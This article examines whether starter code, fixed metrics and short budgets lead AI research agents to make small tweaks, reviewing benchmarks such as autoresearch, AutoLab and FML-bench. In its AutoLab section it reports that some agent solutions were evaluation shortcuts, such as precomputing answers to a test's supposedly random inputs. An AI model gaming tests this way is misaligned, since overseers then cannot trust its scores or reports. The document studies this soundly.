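# Do starter code, fixed benchmarks and short budgets make AI research agents choose small changes?

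## How are AI research agents usually set up, and what counts as a small change?

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that proposes experiments, writes the code for them and runs them by itself. It is usually asked to improve an existing machine learning system, such as by training a small language model to a lower error or fine-tuning a model to solve more puzzles. Companies and academic groups build these agents to speed up AI research, and test them to learn how much of that research they can already do. In these tests, most agents tune settings or combine known techniques, and new methods are rare.

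AI research agents may choose small changes because they are limited or cautious, or because the tests make small changes the sensible thing to try. The *set-up* is everything that the experimenters fix for the agent (code, score, time, hardware and instructions).

### One cycle of autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small public code repository. An agent works overnight on a single graphics processor (GPU), trying to make a small language model better at predicting text.

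The setup has three main files. The first, `prepare.py`, downloads the training data, feeds it to the model and contains the function that computes the score. Neither the agent nor the human edits it. The second, `train.py`, contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer, which is the procedure that updates the model's weights. This file is the *starter code*, the working codebase that the agent has to improve, and the only file it may edit. The third, `program.md`, contains plain-English instructions that the human edits. The model and training process came to just 630 lines of Python (Fortune, 2026), while the training code of a frontier lab is orders of magnitude bigger.

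Suppose the agent suspects that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, is too high. It lowers the number in `train.py` and starts a run. Training stops after five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation, and the script prints a score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent commits the edit to version control and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old file. If the run crashes, the agent tries a few repairs and drops the idea if they fail. The instructions also tell it never to stop and ask a human for input, according to the reading notes *karpathy/autoresearch*. At about 12 runs an hour, the agent logs roughly 100 experiments overnight.

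This procedure is a *keep-or-revert loop*: it keeps a change if the metric improves and undoes it otherwise. The *metric* is the single number by which the agent's result is scored. Here it is validation bits per byte, or `val_bpb`, and lower is better. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a stretch of text that the model did not train on,

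val_bpb = − Σ ln p(correct token) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

The sum is the model's total prediction error in natural-logarithm units. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes in the text gives the average per byte. The average is taken over bytes because their number doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. A model with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess, so its error per token would be higher even if it predicted the whole text equally well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.991 bits per byte for the unedited script, which means that the model gives each correct byte a probability of about one half on (geometric) average.

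### Other set-ups

Conditions vary across four benchmarks. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) enters agents in 75 past contests from Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. RE-Bench consists of seven difficult research-engineering tasks, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to compare agents with human professionals. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 36 tasks, ranging from sorting numbers faster to training a language model from scratch. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents must improve the training algorithm in each of ten frozen research repositories.

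| Set-up | What the agent starts from | Metric | Run budget | Total budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | One working training script | Validation bits per byte, visible after every run | 5 minutes | Open-ended; about 100 runs a night | Karpathy |
| MLE-bench | Task description and dataset, no starter solution | The contest's own metric, converted to medals; no official score until the end | Within the total | 24 hours on one A10 GPU | Chan and colleagues |
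| RE-Bench | A hand-crafted engineering problem | Automatic score for each task | Within the total | 8 hours per task for humans | Kwa and colleagues |
| AutoLab | Correct but deliberately unoptimized code | Speed, error or size, by task; local test script, then a hidden final test | Within the total | 2 to 12 hours | Xu and colleagues |
| AI4AI-Bench | A full research repository | Cheap proxy while working, hidden final metric afterwards | Up to 12 hours for the final run | 4 hours on one B300 GPU | Chi and colleagues |

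The *run budget* is the time or compute allowed for one experiment, and the *total budget* covers the whole project. In autoresearch, the run budget is tiny and the total budget lasts until the human stops the agent. AI4AI-Bench instead limits the agent's working time and allows a long final run. The agent has four hours to read, edit and test, and only after it stops does its code train from scratch for up to twelve hours. During the four hours it can consult a *proxy metric*, a quick measurement that stands in for the final one. In one task, the proxy is a set of easier mathematics problems and the final metric comes from a harder competition. The agent has to predict how a change will behave in a final run that it never sees.

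MLE-bench is an exception because the agent writes its own first solution. AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 tasks drawn from machine-learning papers, also supplies no baseline code. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), it gives agents a problem, a dataset, a target metric and 24 hours on an H200 GPU. If starter code by itself causes small changes, agents in these two suites should behave differently, at least until they have working code of their own to preserve.

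### Why designers choose these conditions

These conditions are mostly meant to solve measurement problems, not to keep the agent's changes small. Karpathy notes that a fixed five-minute run makes experiments directly comparable whatever the agent changes, including the model's size or architecture. Results from different hardware are not comparable, however, because a faster GPU gets more training done in five minutes. Limiting the agent to one file also keeps its edits easy for a human to review.

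The starter code's score is the baseline for measuring an agent's improvement. Chi and colleagues run each repository's original algorithm on the same hardware, with the same time limit and evaluator as the agent's version, so any difference in score must come from the code or from chance, since training is noisy. Xu and colleagues score each task on a scale where the starter code gets 0 and a human-written reference solution gets 0.5 or 1, depending on the task. This lets them average runtimes with error rates and give credit for partial progress. They also require the reference to beat the starter code by a clear margin, which guarantees some *headroom*, the distance between the starter code's score and the best attainable score.

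Cost is another reason for short budgets. Testing one agent on all of MLE-bench, with three 24-hour attempts per contest, would take 5,400 GPU hours. The main AutoLab evaluation took 2,544 hours and 8.6 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues say they chose budgets partly to keep costs tractable, and that some training tasks use small models and short runs so that an agent can fit in several attempts. *ResearchGym* (2026) lists RE-Bench at 8 to 32 hours and about $123, compared with about $1 for ScienceAgentBench, a lighter benchmark. Short runs also limit the time lost to a bad idea, which is five minutes per failed experiment in autoresearch.

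Scoring experiments with a single number means no one has to judge the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the success of the autoresearch pattern to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", because the loss either went down or it did not. A loop that runs 100 times a night could hardly work otherwise, since no human is awake to decide whether each experiment was interesting.

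### Tweaks and algorithmic changes

Chi and colleagues judge the size of a change by what it affects rather than by how many lines it edits, because one line can replace a learning rule and a thousand-line reorganization can leave the training procedure exactly as it was. A *hyperparameter* is a number that the training algorithm takes as given, such as the learning rate. A *tweak* changes hyperparameters, run length, model size or a standard component without changing the learning method. An *algorithmic change* alters how the model learns by changing its loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), its update rule, its supervision or its data.

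The autoresearch script offers examples of both, and they show that "small" here doesn't refer to the effort a change takes or the effect it has. Ferreira and colleagues automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from `train.py` by collecting every constant with a name in capitals. One of them, `MATRIX_LR`, is a learning rate with a default of 0.04. Lowering it to 0.03 is a tweak. Raising `DEPTH`, the number of layers, from 8 to 10 is also a tweak, even though it makes the model noticeably bigger and might move the score a good deal. An agent would make an algorithmic change if it added a second term to the loss, so that the model learned to predict the next token and also the one after it. That might take ten lines and might not help at all, but it would still be an algorithmic change because the model would learn from a different objective.

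To apply the distinction to real submissions, Chi and colleagues sort changes into eight families. Four concern how the run goes:

- how long it trains and how often it saves
- the hyperparameters
- which saved version of the model to keep
- how much trainable capacity to attach, and where

The other four are the loss, the supervision, the update rule and the data. A separate language model reads each submission and assigns it to families, so the labels depend on that model's accuracy. A new loss usually comes with a new learning rate, so the average submission falls into about three families. The useful count is therefore the number of submissions that change anything on the learning side.

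Some changes are hard to classify, most commonly a swap to a known optimizer. If an agent replaces AdamW, a standard optimizer, with Lion, another published one, it has replaced the update rule, so the change is algorithmic if we classify changes by what they touch. Yet the agent has invented nothing, and the edit may amount to calling a different library function. It is clearest to count the swap as algorithmic and assess novelty separately, because agents could easily change how the model learns fairly often while rarely inventing anything.

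Learning-rate schedules are harder to classify. Chi and colleagues list schedules under algorithmic design in their introduction but put training hyperparameters on the run side when they classify changes. Changing the fraction of the run over which the learning rate declines looks like a tweak, but a schedule that adjusts to the model's own errors looks like more. None of the eight families is specifically for architecture. Replacing one standard activation function with another is a tweak, but a new kind of layer fits neither definition well, and autoresearch lets agents change the architecture freely. Counts from different studies will therefore not match exactly.

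### Two explanations, and how to tell them apart

On the *environment explanation*, agents make small changes because the set-up makes these the best choice. In the strong form, small changes are the only rational choice, so anyone trying to get the best score under these conditions, even a brilliant human, would stick to them. In the weak form, the set-up only makes small changes more likely, and the same agent would try algorithmic changes more often under other conditions. The strong form is about payoffs, so one can test it without observing any agent, by checking which changes score best, while the weak form is about how agents behave.

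Neither form depends on a rule against larger changes. In autoresearch the agent may change anything in `train.py`, and the instructions for one AI4AI-Bench task describe the shipped algorithm as "the reference method rather than a mandatory objective." If there is pressure toward small changes, it has to come from what the loop rewards and from the tone of the instructions. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, instructed their code-editing agent to prefer a small gain from deleting code to a large gain from adding complexity.

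The loop itself may also favor small changes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent in a similar loop, says the keep-or-revert rule "structurally imposes greedy hill-climbing" and affects which hypotheses the agent tries. If an idea needs three edits before it improves the result and the agent tests each edit separately, the loop discards the first one. This supports the weak form but doesn't establish the strong one, since an agent could make all three edits before running anything.

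The *model explanation* is that agents make small changes because of their own limits or habits, whatever the set-up. For example, an agent may be unable to devise a better loss function, or it may be able to but not inclined to try. A user quoted in the online discussion *Any human endeavor that can be objectively verified in some environment* reported that models feel "cagy" and "scared" on open-ended problems, and called the lack of novel research "half capability issue and half skill issue." In internet slang, a "skill issue" is the user's fault, so the user was blaming the model and the set-up about equally. This is one person's impression, but it shows that the two explanations can both be partly right.

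Two comparisons would separate the set-up explanation from the model explanation. Suppose an agent makes algorithmic changes in 10% of its experiments. In the first comparison, the same agent gets longer runs or no starter code. If the share rises to 50%, the set-up was limiting the agent; if it stays at 10%, the model explanation becomes more likely. In the second, a different agent works in the original set-up. If that agent reaches 50%, the set-up cannot be the only cause, though the strong form of the set-up explanation could still hold if the bolder agent scored worse. Researchers therefore have to record scores as well as choices, and interpret them carefully, because a more capable agent may be both bolder and better at everything else.

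It also matters whether one counts every change an agent tries or only those it keeps. In a keep-or-revert loop, the final script contains only the changes that were kept. An agent could try twenty new loss functions in a night, see all twenty fail, and end with a script that differs from the original only in its learning rates. The log would show the failed attempts, but a benchmark that classifies only the final submission would put this agent in the same category as one that only tuned learning rates.

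An agent is not fully separate from its set-up, because the model runs inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. When Xu and colleagues moved one model from one harness to another, its average score on 25 tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.64. A comparison of models in different harnesses is therefore partly a comparison of instructions. Earlier set-ups may also shape an agent's habits. Chi and colleagues designed their scoring partly so that developers could use the benchmark to train agents by reinforcement learning, with high scores as the reward. A model trained on many tasks of this kind might learn to favour the changes that score well on them, and keep favouring those changes in settings where they no longer help.

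## How small are the changes agents make?

An early study, *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, February 2025), tested five language models on 13 tasks, such as classifying images, training a small language model and playing repeated games. It concluded that the models could beat the supplied baselines, "usually by finding better hyperparameters", but came up with no novel algorithms or architectures.

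That result comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each run ended after 50 interactions with the computer. Training commands had a time limit, partly to stop agents from simply training a bigger model. Nathani and colleagues define six levels of research ability and deliberately built their benchmark to test the second-lowest, which is improving a baseline that is below the state of the art.

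Nathani and colleagues give no count to support the word "usually". They sorted the agents' actions, half of which were file edits, but did not sort the edits by the kind of change they made. Some of the gains look too large to come from tuning alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, the baseline classified 49.7% of images correctly and the best agent attempt classified 89.5% correctly. That agent probably switched to a better-known type of network, which is a bigger change than tuning but not a new method.

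Edits from an autoresearch loop give a better idea of the typical scale. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) lists several that the loop accepted in its first 60 or so iterations. At iteration 14 the agent raised one constant in the AdamW optimizer from 0.95 to 0.97. At iteration 27 it replaced the model's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, with RMSNorm, a simple and widely used alternative. At iteration 39 it switched to longer stretches of text, with fewer in each batch. All three are tweaks, but *Beneath the Diff* classifies them under "optimizer", "architecture" and "data", which makes the search sound broad. Counting which parts of the code an agent touches can therefore make its changes look bigger than they are.

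### Three novel solutions out of 252

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a much more careful count in *Beyond Final Scores*. They ran seven models three times each on the 36 AutoLab tasks, for 756 runs in total. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0. All used the Claude Code harness, and each task kept its original budget of 2 to 12 hours. Only seven of the tasks involve developing a model. Of the rest, 15 involve making software more efficient, ten are puzzles, and four involve writing fast GPU code.

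For each model and task, Li and colleagues took the best-scoring of the three runs, which left 252 solutions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, acted as judge and put each solution into one of eight categories, based on the difference between the starting and final code, the commit history, the agent's journal and a description of the standard technique for the task. The examples below come from the judge's instructions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

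| Category | What the agent did | Example and score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Changed only numbers | Retuned the fine-tuning of an image generator to a cartoon style (1.0) |
| Training signal or data | Changed the reward, loss or data | Trained on all three available datasets and gave partial credit for answers (0.93) |
| Structural swap | Replaced a naive method with a textbook one | Built an inverted index, the standard structure for text search (1.0) |
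| Stacking | Combined two or more known optimizations | Built the same index and added many known speed-ups (1.0) |
| Search and hard-code | Searched for an answer and wrote it into the code | Found which bits to flip to break an image classifier (0.99) |
| Evaluation shortcut | Exploited the test instead of doing the task | Worked out the test's "random" inputs and stored the answers in advance (1.0) |
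| Novel approach | Went clearly beyond the usual methods for the task | None supplied, so as not to bias the judge |
| Other | Crashed, unfinished or unclassifiable | None supplied |

Stacking was the largest category for every model and accounted for 111 of the 252 solutions (44.0%). Another 16 (6.3%) were evaluation shortcuts, half of them by GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues reviewed by hand every solution that the judge had labelled novel and kept the label for three (1.2%), so evaluation shortcuts were about five times as common as novel solutions.

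The three novel solutions came from different models:

- GLM-5.2 designed a logic circuit that compares two numbers without any spare helper bits. It combined Fredkin gates, which swap two bits if a third bit is on, with a way of writing logical functions using only AND and exclusive OR.
- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It built its solution around optical flow, which describes how each part of the image moves, so that the model could shift the previous frame and then correct it.
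- LongCat 2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits of its weights as possible. The standard method ranks bits by their estimated effect on the error. LongCat instead found a few bits in the normalization layers that act as a chokepoint for the whole network.

None of these solutions contains a new basic technique, as Li and colleagues themselves point out. Optical flow, for example, is decades old. Only the agent's way of looking at the task was new. Kimi's solution is the only one about training a model, so the study has at most one novel approach to machine learning in the narrow sense.

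The count is probably low. The judge had instructions to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure, and the human review covered only solutions already labelled novel, so it could lower the number but never raise it. The judge also ignored anything an agent had tried and then undone. Keeping only the best of three runs excludes more original ideas, since one is dropped whenever a conventional attempt at the same task scored higher. With only three novel solutions out of 252, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.2% and 3.4%, even if the solutions were independent. Three is also too few to conclude much from the fact that Opus and GPT-5.5, the two models with the highest best-of-three scores, produced none of them.

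The other 249 solutions were not necessarily all tweaks. Rewriting the reward function is an algorithmic change, but the judge classifies it as "training signal or data" if practitioners would recognize the approach.

Agents rarely failed because they couldn't write working code. Li and colleagues scored how reliably each of seven models turned its proposed changes into valid results, and all scored between 0.88 and 0.97 out of 1. But most of those changes used familiar techniques, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the agents could have implemented less familiar ones. Li and colleagues describe current agents as "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". They also warn that their findings on novelty mainly describe optimization tasks of this kind and may not extend to more open-ended scientific discovery.

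*Auto-FL-Research* (2026) reports larger changes by an agent working on federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stay with their separate owners. The agent added new model architectures, optimization rules and ways to prevent overfitting. Its harness was fixed too, so a fixed harness doesn't by itself confine an agent to tuning. It is less clear whether the gains required these larger changes. *Auto-FL-Research* compares the agent with scripted hyperparameter search at the same budget on only four tasks, and says that stronger causal claims would need more such controls.

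### Are agents at least good at tuning?

If agents mostly tune hyperparameters, they are competing with software built to do that. Ferreira and colleagues compared the two on autoresearch. They gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each and repeated every method three times. Most of the methods could change only the 14 hyperparameters in the script.

Two of the classical methods were TPE and CMA-ES, neither of which uses any knowledge of neural networks. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then estimates the density of each possible setting *x* among the good trials, *l*(*x*), and among the others, *g*(*x*). It proposes settings for which *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) is high. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws settings from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess, then moves, stretches and resizes that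 distribution towards the settings that scored well.

The table gives the main results. The unedited script scores about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better). Ferreira and colleagues measured step size by rescaling the range of each numerical hyperparameter to 0 to 1 and averaging the distance between consecutive trials.

| Method | What it may change | Best score (mean of 3 repeats) | Trials that ran out of memory | Average step |
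|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% | 0.057 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 | 56% | 1.382 |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 | 16% | 0.580 |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 | 11% | 0.413 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 | 12% | Not measured |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 | 5% | Not measured |
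| Centaur (CMA-ES with Opus 4.6) | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 | 17% | 0.499 |

When the agent could change only the 14 hyperparameters, it barely improved on the original script. It did worse than random search, even though more than half of the random trials crashed. The agent settled early into a narrow region and made tiny adjustments there, although its prompt told it to "Be creative but principled". Under the same conditions, TPE took steps about seven times as large and found far better settings.

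So the agent's small steps were not the best choice here, and the set-up's payoffs cannot justify them. This gives the model explanation only limited support, because the result is about the size of hyperparameter changes rather than the choice between tuning and new algorithms, and the agent ran on a fairly small open model with its reasoning mode turned off. Ferreira and colleagues did not repeat this part of the test with a frontier model.

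Letting the agent edit the code helped a lot. The same Qwen model reached 0.9814, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it, but Opus seems to have tied with them. It slightly beat CMA-ES and trailed TPE by 0.0002, which is less than the standard deviation between repeats (0.0027 for Opus and 0.0019 for TPE).

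The agent was free to rewrite the model, the optimizer and the training loop, but it did only about as well as a program that could adjust 14 numbers. The scores are consistent with either edits that were mostly tuning or real algorithmic changes that gained little in five-minute runs.

The best method was Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES runs the search and a language model can revise its proposal on 30% of trials. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and a memory-intensive attention pattern. The language model changed these to 64, which suits the hardware better, and a less demanding pattern, which gave that run a new best score. Language models evidently contribute useful knowledge about tuning, but they are worse at keeping track of a long search. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the 27B model 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902.

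All of this evidence comes from one task with a very small language model. The agents had no tools for looking up papers or documentation, and developers have since released much stronger models than Opus 4.6.

### Does a 94% share for architecture show invention?

Xiaoyi Li (2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Li reports that architecture explains 94% of the variance in performance and hyperparameters only 6%, and concludes that the agents were doing "genuine architecture search".

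The agents did not write new architectures from scratch. They filled in a structured form, choosing from a menu:

- six backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn video frames into lists of numbers
- five encoders, which combine those numbers over time
- four ways of pooling the result into one summary
- three loss functions
- several options each for batch size, learning-rate schedule, clip length and number of training passes

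Together these make 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate. The best result paired V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, with Zipformer, an encoder from speech recognition. Xiaoyi Li notes that no human had proposed this combination, and it may well have been a good find, but both parts already existed.

The 94% figure comes from an analysis of variance. It puts experiments with the same backbone and encoder into one group and computes

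η² = Σ nₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here *yᵢ* is the score of experiment *i*, ȳ is the average of all scores, and group *k* has *nₖ* experiments with an average score of ȳₖ. The numerator measures how much the group averages vary, and the denominator measures how much all the scores vary. An η² of 0.94 means that 94% of the variation in scores is between groups.

The share of score variance that architecture explains depends on how much the options differ in quality, which is separate from how the agent spends its time. Suppose an agent runs ten experiments with a bad architecture and scores about 0.50, then switches to a good one and tunes hyperparameters for 90 experiments, scoring about 0.90. Suppose also that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance between groups is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.0144, and the variance within them is 0.02² = 0.0004. Architecture then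 explains 0.0144/0.0148, or 97%, of the variance, even though the agent changed the architecture only once in 100 experiments and didn't invent anything.

Something similar probably happened with the dashcam videos. V-JEPA 2 reached an average precision of 0.9245, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system ranks real collisions above other clips. One of the image-only backbones never scored above 0.556. Among the experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained 3.5% of the variance. Most of the 94% therefore seems to come from the gap between one suitable backbone and several unsuitable ones.

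The 94% figure also depends heavily on which experiments are counted. Software bugs spoiled much of the campaign. For example, the system silently ignored the agents' choice of loss function for a while, and it scored 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. The 94% covers 838 experiments run after the repairs, or 8% of the total. In a larger set of 1,299 that includes earlier runs, the share is 79%. When Xiaoyi Li took ten experiments from each group, so that popular combinations no longer dominated, the share fell to 50%.

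Xiaoyi Li also tested 31 randomly chosen configurations on a second dataset, collision videos from FedEx vehicles. Architecture explained 75% of the variance, and a different backbone performed best. Li takes this as confirmation that the framework discovers architectures suited to each task. But because random picks can also produce a high share, a high share isn't evidence that an agent is searching creatively.

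After the repairs, the agents proposed one idea that was not among the listed options. They joined the outputs of three backbones into a single longer input and tried more than 50 versions, the best of which ranked tenth overall with 0.9010. Joining features is a familiar technique, but its absence from the list makes it better evidence of initiative than the 94%. The agents also tried all the encoder families instead of settling on the first that worked, but their prompts demanded variety, and the search widened again when those demands took effect. Agents may well explore more architectures when instructed to, though Xiaoyi Li ran no comparison without the demand.

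A more useful measure is how much each kind of change adds to the final improvement. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) sets out such a design, with 3,106 training runs on three kinds of sequence data. It compares a fixed default model, an agent that may only tune hyperparameters, a random search over architectures, and an agent that may change the architecture as well. The total gain then splits into two parts:

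total gain = (best tuning-only − default) + (best full agent − best tuning-only)

The second part is what the freedom to change the architecture adds beyond tuning.

When the same arithmetic is applied to the autoresearch results, the share of the gain credited to code access depends on how good the tuner is. The Qwen agent that could edit code improved the score by 0.0096, and the Qwen agent that could only tune improved it by 0.0006, so access to the code accounts for 94% of the gain. But TPE improved the score by 0.0142 through tuning the original script alone, more than the code-editing agent did, so measured against TPE, access to the code added nothing. A weak tuner makes code changes look valuable, and some of those changes may just be better hyperparameters that the agent set while editing the code.

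### Why the counts do not identify a cause

All of these studies observed agents under conditions that could produce small changes. Nathani and colleagues supplied a baseline for each task, Li and colleagues supplied working but deliberately unoptimized code, and Xiaoyi Li supplied a menu. In each study, the agents worked towards a score. Li and colleagues compared seven models and tried other harnesses in a separate experiment, but they classified only the solutions from the shared harness. None of the studies recounted the agents' changes after removing the starter code or extending the budget. Nathani and colleagues mention that their software can run a harder version of a task without starter code, which is close to the comparison needed.

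A low count of large changes doesn't show why agents make so few. An agent that cannot think of a new loss function may submit the same script as one that thinks of several but correctly expects a better learning rate to beat them all in the time available. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the new loss functions would have scored.

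## When is a small change the rational choice?

An agent can't know in advance how a new loss function would score, but it can compare the loss function's odds with those of another small change. A simple model, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, shows when the small change is the better choice.

### Gain per run

Suppose the agent can try two kinds of change. A tweak takes one run and has probability *p* of improving the score by *g*. A bold idea, such as a new loss function, takes *k* runs, because the agent has to get the code working and then retune the learning rate. It has probability *q* of improving the score by *G*. If either fails, the keep-or-revert loop restores the old code, so the agent loses only the runs it used.

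On average, tweaks gain *pg* per run and bold ideas gain *qG*/*k*. The bold idea is the better choice if *qG*/*k* is larger than *pg*, which means

G/g > pk/q

Let *p* be 0.03, close to the rate in one of Karpathy's longer runs, where the agent kept about 20 of 700 changes. Let *k* be 40 and *q* be 0.1. Then *pk*/*q* = 0.03 × 40 / 0.1 = 12. The bold idea is about three times as likely to succeed as a single tweak, but it has to gain at least 12 times as much to justify using 40 runs.

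The gain required of a bold idea can be hard to achieve. If a typical tweak in autoresearch gained 0.001 bits per byte, the bold idea would have to gain 0.012. The best method that Ferreira and colleagues tested gained about 0.017 in 24 hours of GPU time, so a single idea would have to achieve around 70% of that gain.

The total budget affects the choice only if it is too small to complete the bold idea, which takes 40 runs. An agent that spends all of its *B* runs on tweaks can expect to gain *Bpg*. If it tries one bold idea and spends the rest on tweaks, it can expect *qG* + (*B* − *k*)*pg*. The difference is *qG* − *kpg*, which does not depend on *B*, so an agent with 1,000 runs should make the same choice as one with 50. In autoresearch, 40 runs take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which fits easily into a night.

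The model is biased against bold ideas in one respect, because it assumes the agent finishes all 40 runs before it learns anything. If the agent instead recognizes and drops 70% of the bad ideas within ten runs, the average falls to about 21 runs per idea, and the required ratio falls from 12 to 6.3. Dropping bad ideas early therefore helps almost as much as doubling the odds of success. Dropping good ideas too early raises the required ratio, because it lowers *q*.

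### When the tweaks run out

The assumption of constant returns is the weakest part of the model. The first adjustment to a learning rate may help a good deal, but the tenth probably won't. Suppose the chance that a tweak succeeds falls as exp(−*n*/200), where *n* is the number of tweaks already tried. The required ratio becomes

12 × exp(−n/200)

A bold idea has to gain 12 times as much as a tweak at first, but only about 4.4 times as much after 200 runs and the same amount after about 500.

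The total budget now matters too, because an agent that sets aside 40 runs for a bold idea gives up its last 40 tweaks, which are the least promising. With 100 runs in total, the bold idea has to gain 8.1 times as much as a tweak, compared with 4.0 times as much with 240 runs and only 0.4 times as much with 700. Longer budgets favor bold ideas because the last tweaks are nearly worthless by then.

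This decay is probably too fast for autoresearch. Starting from a 3% success rate, it would allow about six successful tweaks however long the agent ran, but Karpathy's agent found about 20. The model also leaves out how a successful bold idea can make tweaking worthwhile again. For example, a new loss function usually needs new settings.

There is some evidence that the supply of easy improvements matters. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, with the same language model (GPT-5.4) in every agent and 100 steps per attempt. One agent was a version of autoresearch with its keep-or-revert loop. Another, The AI Scientist v2, kept a tree of alternative versions and could return to any of them. Their average improvements were nearly equal, at 0.192 and 0.193 respectively, on a scale where 1 is roughly the distance from the worst possible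 score to the best.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into nine where code changes often improved the score and nine where they rarely did. They also built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts out like autoresearch but switches strategy if its best score has barely moved in 50 steps. It then starts as many as three new branches, and the first idea in each must use a different mechanism from the others, not just different hyperparameters. Autoresearch ranked first of the seven agents on the tasks where code changes often helped and sixth on the tasks where they rarely did. AdaptiveSearch ranked in the top two on both groups and had the best overall average, 0.208.

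The depletion argument predicts this, but the evidence is fairly weak. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks after seeing the results, and AdaptiveSearch's lead is small compared with the variation between repeats. Keeping only improvements is also different from making small changes. Autoresearch's final code was further from the baseline than most other agents' code, presumably because many accepted edits added up.

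### Averages, maximums and the appeal of risk

Experimenters often test an agent several times, and how they combine the scores affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent works for three nights of 100 runs each, with constant returns. If it only makes tweaks, it can expect three successes a night. If it tries one bold idea each night, it uses 40 runs on that idea and has 60 left for tweaks.

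If the experimenters average the three nights, the bold idea still has to gain 12 times as much as a tweak, because failed nights count as much as successful ones. If they take the best of the three, one success is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. The tweaking agent also benefits from this rule, since its best night will have about 4.5 successes, but the required ratio still falls to about 7.

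Average scores penalize bold ideas even more when broken code scores zero instead of the baseline score, because bold ideas break more often. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of scoring to train a language model, Qwen3-30B. Qwen proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and an automated system coded and ran each proposal. The researchers then trained Qwen to favor proposals that scored well, with failed code scoring zero.

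Qwen learned to make safe suggestions. The average score rose, but the best score in each batch did not. At the start, 51 of 128 proposals were versions of two simple ideas, and by the end 119 of 128 were. One idea was to replace one standard normalization layer with another, and the other was to average several saved copies of the model.

Si and colleagues also compared the average and best results of different kinds of idea in a separate experiment, where three stronger models searched for improvements without any training. In one task, the models had to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so that a small model would solve more mathematics problems. In the other, they had to train a small language model to a lower loss. Si and colleagues counted an idea as tuning if it only required changing existing settings, and as algorithmic if it needed new code, so the algorithmic category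 includes some changes to architecture.

| Task and model | Tuning, average | Tuning, best | Algorithmic, average | Algorithmic, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-5 | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Language model loss, GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
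| Language model loss, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Language model loss, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

The starter code scored 48.0% on the first task (higher is better) and 3.255 on the second (lower is better). Algorithmic ideas did worse on average in five of the six comparisons but produced the best result in four. These results alone suggest that tuning is the better choice when the goal is a good average, while trying algorithmic ideas is better when only the best result matters.

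The second half of that conclusion is less well supported than the first. GPT-5 proposed 19 algorithmic ideas for every tuning idea on the mathematics task, so the algorithmic ideas had far more chances to produce a high score. Sonnet divided its proposals most evenly between the two kinds, and among its proposals tuning won one comparison and tied the other. Sonnet reached the winning entry by first finding that a simpler loss worked better than GRPO's and then tuning the settings around it, so the entry was only partly tuning. The comparison is also unfair to algorithmic ideas because each idea got a single run, so one that needed a few more runs of tuning to beat the starter code counted as a failure.

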